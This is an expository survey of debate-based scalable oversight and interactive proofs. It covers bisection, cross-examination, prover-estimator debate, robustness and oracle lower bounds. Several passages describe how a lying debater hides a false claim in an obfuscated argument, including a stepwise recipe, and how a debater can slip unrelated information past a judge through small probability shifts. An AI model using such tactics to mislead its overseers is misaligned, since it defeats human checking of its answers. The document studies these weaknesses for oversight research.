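Alice makes the ∃ choices and wants H to output true, while Bob makes the ∀ choices and wants H to output false. With two statements, Alice can force a win exactly when she has a statement x that no reply y can defeat. Each further statement adds another quantifier, and polynomially many statements are enough for every problem in PSPACE, as in the chess-like game of Feige and colleagues.

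Bisection is one way to write such a formula. A claim about a long computation is true if there is a middle state such that, for each half, the computation leads from the half's first state to its last. Alice supplies the middle state, and Bob chooses the half. A computation with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, say 2^m, but m rounds reduce it to a single step that H can check.

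The honest debater, however, has to know the middle state after 2^(m−1) steps. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting all the primes below 2ⁿ. The debaters narrow down a false count by halving the range, as the provers do in refereed learning, and after n rounds the judge tests whether one number is prime. For n = 200, the judge does 200 easy additions and one primality test. But the best method Irving and colleagues cite for an exact count takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 10³⁰, so no real debater could give the honest answers. The PSPACE result therefore requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

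### From bisection to debate

The parts of a bisection protocol have counterparts in a debate:

| Bisection | Debate |
|---|---|
| the trace of a computation | the complete argument for an answer |
| a disputed stretch of the trace | a disputed subclaim |
| posting a midpoint | breaking a claim down into smaller ones |
| a Merkle proof of one word in memory | a passage or image detail that the judge can see is genuine |
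| the check of a single step | a human judgement on the last subclaim |
| an honest prover | a debater that defends the true answer and attacks false subclaims |

Debate has a counterpart to the Merkle proof because the material may be too large to show to a person. Irving and colleagues mention a photograph of the sky with ten billion pixels. A debater can show the judge one small region of it, but this helps only if the debater cannot fake the region. Similarly, debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

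Bisection also relies on a step function that everyone accepts, but arguments have no such rule. Debaters can break a claim down in many ways, and people may disagree about whether the subclaims would establish it.

Human answers also vary. If seven out of ten lawyers find a clause ambiguous, two honest debaters may predict different verdicts, much as two honest provers with different GPUs may compute different states. Irving and colleagues note that their bisection method for simulating a long process works only if the process is deterministic.

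### Oracles and relativizing protocols

Computer scientists model the judge as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a computation can consult but not inspect. Formally, an oracle is a function from questions of some fixed length l to the answers 0 and 1. A machine writes down a question, such as "Does this study contain a clear flaw?", and the text of the study, then receives the answer in one step. Search engines, cameras and databases can also serve as oracles.

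A protocol *relativizes* if it still works when the computation, the provers and the verifier can all query the same arbitrary oracle. Bisection relativizes because the proof that the honest prover wins depends only on the verifier's ability to check one step, and if that step is an oracle query, the verifier can make the same query.

Sum-check does not relativize, because it needs a formula for every gate. The formula for an AND gate, xy, is defined for all numbers, so the verifier can use it even at points where there is no gate. A person can judge whether a clause is ambiguous, but no formula extends that judgement to a value such as 10 modulo 101, which doesn't correspond to any clause.

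Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1997) proved that this weakness is not limited to one technique. For almost every oracle, a single prover cannot convince a verifier of everything in the corresponding version of PSPACE, although it can when there is no oracle. It cannot even establish every true claim of the kind that one counterexample would refute. For example, suppose a prover claims that a judge would object to none of 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts. If the judge would object to exactly one, the verifier has almost no chance of finding it. An opposing debater with unlimited power can name that text, so the judge has to read only that one.

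Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall argued in 2025 that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes this claim as motivation. An AI system's task may depend on human preferences, real-world data or another powerful model. Nobody can write any of these down as a circuit, so a theorem that needs the circuit doesn't apply to such a task. Chen and colleagues explain that the debate result for PSPACE relativizes and the single-prover result does not, which is a reason to add a second prover.

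Requiring a protocol to work with every oracle may be stricter than necessary. Such a protocol will work with a human judge, but human judgement has regularities that a protocol might be able to exploit. Chen and colleagues take this approach with one prover, where it is needed because no single-prover protocol can handle every computation that consults an oracle.

### Debaters with limited computing power

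In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They describe the task as a machine M that follows agreed instructions, which may be in ordinary language, and consults the judge when the instructions call for a judgement. This restores the agreed step function, since every step either follows from the instructions or is a question for the judge. The verifier is a simple program that enforces the rules and passes questions to the judge.

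Both debaters need to know how the judge would answer, and they predict this from what they learned in training instead of asking. Only the verifier consults real people, so the human effort depends on how many questions it asks.

Suppose first that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that M outputs 1, and Bob disagrees. The simplest protocol is a bisection. In each round, Alice gives the state at the midpoint and Bob says which half is wrong. The protocol uses no hashes, so the verifier has to read a complete state in every round.

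A second protocol avoids this by using *cross-examination*, an idea that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, trace to their team's work at OpenAI in 2019:

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript of the computation.
2. Bob names one entry that he considers wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

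The written transcript serves as a history commitment, because Alice cannot change an entry after Bob has attacked it. More generally, cross-examination lets the verifier and the debaters question separate copies of an AI system that cannot communicate with each other. For a language model, this can be as simple as removing the earlier messages from its input. A lie is hard to keep consistent across copies that cannot see each other's answers.

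A transcript that leads to a false output contains at least one wrong step, and an honest Bob can find it by running the computation himself. Neither debater needs to do much more work than the computation requires.

### A judge whose answers vary

For a judge who doesn't always give the same answer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice state probabilities. She claims that M outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and the debate goes through M's steps in order:

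1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the entries so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The entry is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
3. Bob can accept this and go on to the next step, or stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.
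4. If Bob disputes it, the verifier collects many independent answers to that one question. Alice wins if the share of 1s is close enough to her probability, and Bob wins if it isn't.
5. If Bob never objects, the last entry decides the debate. Alice wins if it is 1.

For example, suppose Alice says that a study has a 0.75 probability of being judged flawed. The debaters supply 0.62 and 0.71, which add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records the study as flawed. If either debater chooses its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other debater cannot influence it.

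Alice can still misstate each probability by slightly less than the verifier can detect, and over thousands of steps these small errors may add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the computation can be. A machine is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the judge's probabilities by at most δ on every question changes the probability that M outputs 1 by less than Kδ. An honest Bob catches nearly all misstatements of 1/(150K) or more, so the remaining ones can change the final probability by less than

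K · 1/(150K) = 1/150.

Allowing for other small errors, such as an unlucky sample of answers, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. If the debate were run about 130 times, the majority verdict would be 99 percent reliable.

The table lists the resources required, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the size of its state, and l is the length of a question to the judge.

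| Judge and protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Answers needed from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistent, halving | T log T | S log T | constant (at most one question) |
| consistent, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant (at most one question) |
| varying, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The K² comes from polling. To measure a proportion ten times as precisely, a pollster needs a hundred times as many answers. The verifier polls people about only one step, so the total number of steps doesn't affect how many answers it needs. The protocol saves human effort if K² is much smaller than T. In the worst case K is proportional to T, and there is no saving.

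Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised this theorem in Lean 4, with slightly different rules and constants. They advise readers to trust the constants in the Lean version when in doubt.

The debaters can also propose the solution themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and gives instructions for choosing and analysing studies. In another version, Alice writes those instructions and justifies each part of them. Bob can then attack a step in the justification as well as a step in the work. The debate needs essentially the same resources, provided that a person with enough time could check the whole argument. If a very capable system does work that no human-readable argument of feasible length could justify, the theorems do not cover it.

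### Reviewing a contract

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use legal contracts to motivate their protocols, because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars and expert reading is expensive. Suppose a contract has 500 clauses, and the instructions list 20 requirements for each, such as "No deadline can be read in two ways." A lawyer who spent two minutes on each of the 10,000 resulting questions would need about 333 hours.

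If all lawyers would give the same answers, cross-examination reduces the lawyer's work to two minutes. Alice writes down 10,000 answers and claims that the contract meets every requirement. Bob disputes entry 4,227, which concerns the seventh requirement for clause 212. The verifier shows a lawyer that clause and any others it refers to, and the lawyer's answer decides the debate. If the contract were ten times as long, the debaters would have ten times as much work, but the lawyer would still answer one question.

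Lawyers disagree. Suppose nine in ten would approve a sound clause and one in ten would approve a flawed one. A rule that requires 10,000 approvals in a row would then reject practically every sound contract. Even if lawyers were far more consistent, the result would be extremely sensitive to small changes in their approval rate. If they approved sound clauses 99.999 percent of the time, a sound contract would pass 90 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, it would pass only 37 percent of the time. K is therefore at least about 6,000, and K² is at least about 36 million, far more than the 10,000 questions in the review.

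The instructions can make the review less sensitive by asking 101 lawyers each question and using the majority answer. If the lawyers are right nine times in ten, K is then below 5. The computation becomes 101 times longer, but the extra answers require no human time because the debaters predict them.

However, the constant in the theorem is enormous. When Bob disputes a probability, the verifier in the paper's protocol collects

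192 · (150K)² · ln 100

answers to the disputed question. This is about 20 million for K = 1 and about 500 million for K = 5. Asking 101 lawyers all 10,000 questions would take only about a million answers, so here the protocol would cost more human effort than it saves. It would pay off only for a review that needed more than 500 million answers.

The theorem has to work for every computation with the same K, but this contract needs much less precision. If Alice misstated every probability by 15 percentage points, for example by giving 75 percent instead of 90, the chance that even one of the 10,000 majority decisions would change would be under 0.1 percent. Bob can therefore ignore misstatements of less than 15 points, and a poll of 200 lawyers would almost always expose a larger one. If each lawyer spent two minutes on it, the poll would take less than seven hours in total.

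A poll measures what lawyers say, even if most of them are wrong. If nine in ten overlook a flaw, an honest Alice must report that they would approve the clause, and Bob has no grounds to object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle a judge who answers some questions wrongly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists two related assumptions that a developer would have to defend: that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough, and that the result is not sensitive to small changes in probabilities.

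The verifier's tolerance also lets Alice influence the judge on other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can shift her stated probabilities slightly to convey information unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without making her lose. They propose that the cross-examiner look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This limits how much Alice can convey but requires more work from the verifier, and it does not guarantee that the transcript conveys nothing unrelated to the question.

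### How much the verifier has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and debate combined a verifier must read to reach the right verdict. They call this minimum the *debate query complexity*. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a deterministic verifier.

Suppose the question is what a known circuit with a billion gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts her values or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads 30 bits to find out which gate he named, then three more for that gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the total is at most

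log₂ s + 3.

The debate can instead follow the circuit down from the output, with the debaters taking turns to choose an input. The verifier then reads about one bit per layer. For a circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers, that is about 1,000 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. A verifier that reads three bits, choosing each after seeing the last, has one possible place to read first, two to read second and four to read third, which makes seven in total. A verifier that reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look, so it must read at least log₂ n bits to cover an input of n bits. For a million-bit input, that is 20.

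The debaters can also debate the verifier's own reasoning. If a verifier could read a whole debate and work out the winner in polynomial time, Alice can write out that calculation instead, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The verifier then checks only the disputed step. With this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a verifier can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory and a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input size. Letting the verifier toss coins does not improve the result for these problems.

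It would be hard to prove that any particular problem needs much more than log₂ n bits. Proving that a problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound of this kind is about 5n, and complexity theorists have found it very hard to improve.

The result is encouraging for human oversight, but bits are a poor measure of human effort. In the billion-gate example, a program can read the 30 bits that identify the gate. A person may need an hour to decide whether a legal argument is sound, although the verdict is a single bit. Debating the verifier's reasoning also requires Alice to write out that reasoning gate by gate, which nobody can do when the verifier is a person.

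These figures don't include the debaters' search for a false subclaim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty of this search depends on how Alice breaks down her claim. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie may be enough to reverse the result, and Bob may have to check all 50.

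In their protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her breakdown is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the breakdown, and has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ measures sensitivity and is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, Bob needs about ρ^d attempts to reach a false claim at the bottom. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 1,000 attempts, even though splitting each claim into 99 subclaims would give 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

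Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can substantially improve on ρ^d if it treats human judgement as a black box. The search may therefore be infeasible for arguments that are very sensitive at every level. A liar can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw neither debater can find.

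## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In bisection, the honest prover can compute the correct state at any midpoint, so it knows which half of a disputed stretch contains an error. In a debate, the liar may choose how to break the question down, and can divide an easy question into hard subclaims. An honest opponent then knows that one of the subclaims is false but not which one.

Suppose the question is whether a 617-digit number N is prime, and N is the product of two secret primes of similar size. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that N is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one factor lies in that interval, so 99 of her subclaims are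 true and one is false. She places the boundaries so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any range.

If Bob picks a subclaim at random, he has a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. Each range is far too large to search, so Alice splits the one he picks into 100 smaller ranges, and they repeat the process. If Bob picks a true subclaim at any level, everything below it is also true, and Alice can defend it honestly. The chance that he picks the false subclaim five times in a row is one in 10 billion, and reaching single numbers would take more than 150 levels.

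A judge who rules for Alice whenever Bob fails to expose a false subclaim will nearly always accept her lie. If the judge instead rules against any argument that an opponent says is flawed somewhere, Alice will lose, but so will an honest debater who gives a correct 100-step proof that the Miller–Rabin test works, because a liar can claim that one of the steps is wrong. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If half of all 100-step arguments are sound and the other half contain one false step, finding one randomly chosen step correct raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50 to 50.25 percent. Finding 50 different steps correct raises it to only 67 percent.

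### Debates between people

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people could construct such arguments in ordinary language. Their team had been testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would be careful readers who could not solve the debated problem themselves.

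Dishonest debaters first relied on evasion and ambiguous wording, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Cross-examination was less useful against liars who didn't know where the flaw in their argument was, since they could answer every question consistently.

Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been written. The debaters' probabilities for the final subclaims differed by at most a few points, such as 100 percent versus 96 percent, so the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to rule for the honest side.

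They also gave a recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, as far as the debaters know, and makes two subclaims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can defend each subclaim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four subclaims, then eight. After seven levels there are 128 subclaims, and only one is false. To find it, Bob would have to settle seven statements that neither debater can settle.

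Barnes and Christiano don't report how often these arguments won. In a 2025 reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for every claim. She also thought the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The experiments therefore show that the problem can arise in natural debates, but not how common it is.

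Barnes and Christiano did not expect the prime-number example itself to defeat a debate. An honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of N, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof, but failing to find a factor is poor evidence for Alice's argument. Physics experts found this kind of explanation harder to give. They may distrust an argument because years of solving problems have taught them that its approach tends to get messy, and they can be right even if they can't justify their distrust to a layperson.

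Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this has a drawback, because an AI system may reach its answer by a short computation even though the version a person could judge is too long to write down.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving presented a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw, Alice cannot do this reliably.

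The main theorem of the first version contained an error, which three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed. The corrected protocol is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It has d levels of subclaims and a setting ρ that limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
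2. The verifier draws yes or no at random, using Bob's probability. If the result matches Alice's answer, she gets 1/ρ^(d+1).
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The verifier draws one combination at random and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
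5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob's answer in step 4 implies for it, and the debate returns to step 3.
7. After d levels, Alice says once more in which direction Bob is wrong, and the judge decides the claim. A fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, supplies the evidence for the judge.

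Alice's payoff in steps 5 and 7 is

w · s · (result − p).

The result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and p is Bob's earlier probability. The sign s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w starts at 1/ρ^d, grows by a factor of ρ at each level and reaches 1 when the judge decides. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

### What a liar can earn

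In a one-level debate about the 100 ranges, suppose the judge can settle whichever range Alice picks. Bob knows N is not prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0, and she earns nothing in step 2. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination the verifier can draw contains one false subclaim, which is consistent with Bob's probability of 0, so Alice earns nothing in step 5 either.

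Bob's answer gives each range a 99 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice picks one and says that 99 percent is too low. If the range contains no factor, she gains 0.01, and if it does, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses both signs and also gives an average of zero.

If Alice secretly knew the factor, she could pick that range, say "too high" and gain 0.99. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this, Irving answered that the theory treats the debaters as the same or similar models, and that Bob should also be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Bob may be unable to defend himself against her arguments.

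### What a truthful prover can earn

Bob can lie too. Suppose Alice makes a true claim in a debate with two levels and ρ = 4. If Bob agreed with her, he would lose only 1/64, the amount in step 2. He avoids this loss by giving her claim a probability of 0, and she replies that that probability is too low.

If Bob gives truthful probabilities for the subclaims, the verifier's draw contradicts his 0, and he loses 1/16. To avoid this, he must misstate the subclaims as well. If Alice's argument is stable enough, he has to misstate at least one of them by 1/4 or more. Alice picks that subclaim, and the weight is now 1/4, so he loses 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16 again, if he returns to the truth. His error can shrink by a factor of four at each level, but the weight grows by the same factor, so he loses 1/16 to avoid losing 1/64.

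This works only if small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the result for the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related.

- **Stable:** A drug is effective if most of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. At least 15 of the 60 must be flawed to remove the majority. If Bob says that a random 15 are flawed, he reverses the result, but he has to misstate each study's probability by 1/4. This breakdown is 4-stable.
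- **Unstable:** A proof is valid if all of its 100 steps are correct, and they are. If Bob says that one random step is wrong, he reverses the result by misstating each step's probability by only 1/100. The smallest possible ρ is 100.

With ρ = 4, a truthful Alice's correct proof can score hardly more than the obfuscated argument about N, which scored zero. In a one-level debate, Bob gives the proof a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is wrong, which puts each step at 99 percent. Alice picks a step, says that 99 percent is too low, and gains 0.01. She would have gained 1/16, or 0.0625, if Bob had been honest, so Bob does better by lying.

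Setting ρ to 100 would make Bob's lie unprofitable, but a truthful Alice would then be guaranteed only 1/10,000 in a one-level debate, and even less with more levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. If ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, this is no better than random search.

Alice needs only one stable way to argue for a true answer. For example, a programmer whose code is hard to check line by line could supply overlapping tests, so that doubts about one test don't matter much. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but their proof uses the definition of stability that the 2026 version replaced. They also left open whether a judge can tell if pieces of evidence are independent.

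The evidence must consist of claims that Alice can answer. Irving pointed out in the comments that the algebra behind sum-check can make almost any problem stable, because one false value changes a polynomial nearly everywhere. But Alice would then have to know the polynomial's values at points that don't correspond to any question she understands.

### The theorem and Bob's computing power

The theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has two parts:

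- **If Alice can answer truthfully:** Suppose she can answer every subclaim in her breakdown on at least a share 1 − γ of questions, and the breakdown is ρ-stable on at least the same share. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Whatever Alice does:** For each of her strategies, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin fixed in advance.

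If η is small enough, Alice must answer nearly every question correctly to earn nearly as much as a truthful prover. To apply this to training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob adapts to it. They set η to ε/ρ^(d+1) and require Alice's arguments to be answerable and stable on almost all questions. In every such equilibrium, up to a small tolerance, she is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions, which is more than 95 percent when ε is 1 percent.

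Up to a constant factor, Bob's strategy needs a circuit of size

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each gate may run Alice once. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. It looks for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that can tell his probabilities from the truth. Whenever there is one, the proof adjusts his probabilities to reduce the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so Alice cannot find his errors well enough to profit from them.

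Nobody can carry out this procedure on a hard problem, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him by other means.

The factor 2^(3q) rules out the 100-way split in its general form. The bound is large even for small debates. Suppose each claim has three supporting pieces of evidence, all true, and any two are enough, which gives ρ = 1.5. With five levels and ε = 5 percent, the formula gives about two billion times n, although the complete argument has only 243 claims at the bottom. In deeper debates, the bound grows with ρ^(2d) and the complete argument with q^d, so the formula guarantees a saving only if ρ² is smaller than q. The actual work may be far less, but the theorem doesn't show that Bob can do it in practice.

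### Whether the protocol is safe without stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability to show that their protocol is useful, but not that it is safe. The second part of the theorem limits a lying Alice's payoff even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw. Without stability, though, a truthful Alice may earn too little, and the protocol then fails to confirm a true answer.

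Barnes agreed that obfuscation was always a problem of this kind, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She praised the formal work but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original report, which include true arguments that are long and unstable. Prover-estimator debate rejects these along with the false ones. Jacob Pfau, also commenting on the post, thought that most people familiar with the problem should still find the result significant. The payoffs in prover-estimator debate determine which arguments to ignore as suspect, a decision the judge would have had to make under the earlier rules.

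The safety claim also has limits. If Alice has no stable arguments, neither truth nor lies earn her a high payoff, so training gives her little reason to be truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers would notice because her average payoff would fall below a known threshold. This check works only if Bob has learned to respond well, since a weak Bob lets a lying Alice earn a high payoff. Developers must also treat a low payoff as inconclusive. If they took it to mean the claim was false, they could dismiss a true warning that only an unstable argument supports.

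The guarantee holds on average over many questions. If Alice lies once in 1,000 questions, the limit on her payoff falls by only 0.1 percent, which can be smaller than the margin η. Such rare lies may be acceptable in routine work, but not where one false answer could cause a disaster. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its requirements, applies its full argument only to low-stakes settings.

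### A guarantee for every question

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues removes the averaging. Bob picks subclaims at random, and he gives each one a weight to decide how likely he should be to pick it. He sets the weights so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the result has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ, the same ρ as in the definition of stability.

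For the drug, Bob gives each of the 60 supporting studies a weight of 1/15, so any 15 of them add up to 1 and all 60 add up to 4. For the 100-step proof, every step needs a weight of 1, because a single error is enough to invalidate the proof, and the total is 100. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, which guarantees his 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. He needs to understand how the subclaims support the main claim, but he doesn't need to know which are false.

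| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to supply | probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth | a test of how sensitive the breakdown is |
| Guarantee against lies | on average over questions | on every question |
| When honesty is the best strategy | if Alice commits first and Bob adapts | whatever the other debater does |
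| Arguments it can confirm | stable ones | the same ones |

An honest strategy that works against every opponent is easier to train than one that depends on the opponent's strategy. But Li and colleagues' protocol still cannot confirm the unstable arguments in Barnes's examples without a random search.

The lower bound holds even if Bob is honest and both he and the verifier can see the complete breakdown. Together they still need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers from the judge, counting Bob's predictions of those answers, to be right with probability 1 − ε. The proof treats human judgement as a black box and assumes that the bottom questions are all different.

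Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed. An expert might quickly see that a lemma about prime numbers is false, but not which range contains a factor of N. The lower bound doesn't rule out such a protocol if it uses the expert's knowledge. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help. Chen, Kalai and Xi use a similar robustness condition for proofs with a single prover.

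### First attempts at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. Two copies of a Llama model with a billion weights debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and larger models judged. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a model with three billion weights, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50 percent. A model with eight billion weights did no better after 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

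Guan and Hou argue that the failure came from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, and not only from the small scale. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the models were small, the debates shallow and the judge's answers noisy. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers instead of giving it the protocol's payoffs. Since the models failed at ordinary questions and the tests included no deliberately hidden flaws, the results provide little evidence about obfuscation.

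In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report better results from training one model to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise its solutions. The critic attacks the complete solution, and the debaters don't break it down recursively, so this method doesn't test prover-estimator debate either.

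## Single-prover proofs for computations that consult a judge

Debate needs an AI system that argues honestly for the correct answer. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having one, since the two debaters would also need equal abilities and the right incentives. Sum-check and the layer-by-layer proof need only one prover, but they don't work for computations that consult an oracle, such as a human judge. Chen and colleagues therefore asked which of these computations a single prover can prove correct.

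### One altered answer among 1,000

Suppose a computation asks a judge 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. The judge would say yes 512 times, so the correct output is "even". A lying prover reverses the judge's answer to one randomly chosen question, reports the other 999 answers correctly, and claims the output is "odd".

A verifier that asks the judge 20 of the questions has a 2 percent chance of finding the altered answer. To find it 99 percent of the time, the verifier has to ask 990.

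A cleverer protocol cannot improve on this. The liar behaves exactly as an honest prover would if the judge had really given the altered answer. In that case the verifier would have to accept, because a proof system must accept honest provers. The verifier can distinguish the two cases only by asking the judge that one question. If the judge's answers are random, nothing in the conversation reveals which question it is. A verifier that asks q questions therefore accepts the lie with probability at least

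1 − q/1000.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves the general impossibility result for a *random oracle*, a fixed function whose answers were chosen at random. The result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange messages and the prover has limited computing power, as *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) explains. Hashes don't help, because the lying prover commits to the altered list from the start and never has to break the commitment.

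### Spot-checking a robust computation

Many computations are less sensitive than this one. If 600 of 1,000 judges say yes, a liar must change 100 answers to remove the majority. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same as long as no more than a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes a later question, the correct answer to the new question does not count as wrong.

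Their definition requires robustness for every input, so a majority vote doesn't qualify if some input splits the judges 501 to 499. Two later papers, one by Goldwasser and Kalai and the other *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), require robustness only for the input in question. A lopsided vote then qualifies even if votes on other inputs are close.

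Suppose a prover has written down 100,000 claimed answers, and its claim can be false only if more than 1 percent of them are wrong. The verifier picks q entries at random and asks the judge those questions. It misses every wrong answer with probability below 0.99^q:

| Answers checked | Chance that a false claim passes |
|---:|---:|
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 459 | 1% |
| 2,759 | one in a trillion |

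These numbers would be the same for a list of ten million answers, but for a list of 1,000, 459 checks would save only about half the judge's work.

### Proofs of proximity

The verifier also has to confirm that the listed answers lead to the claimed output, ideally without reading the whole list. For this, Chen and colleagues use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier can look up any entry in a long input but reads only a few and relies on a prover for the rest. It must accept a valid input, but as *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) explains, a verifier that cannot read everything only has to reject inputs that are *far* from valid. An input is far if it differs from every valid one in at least a chosen share of its entries, so an input with a single wrong entry may pass.

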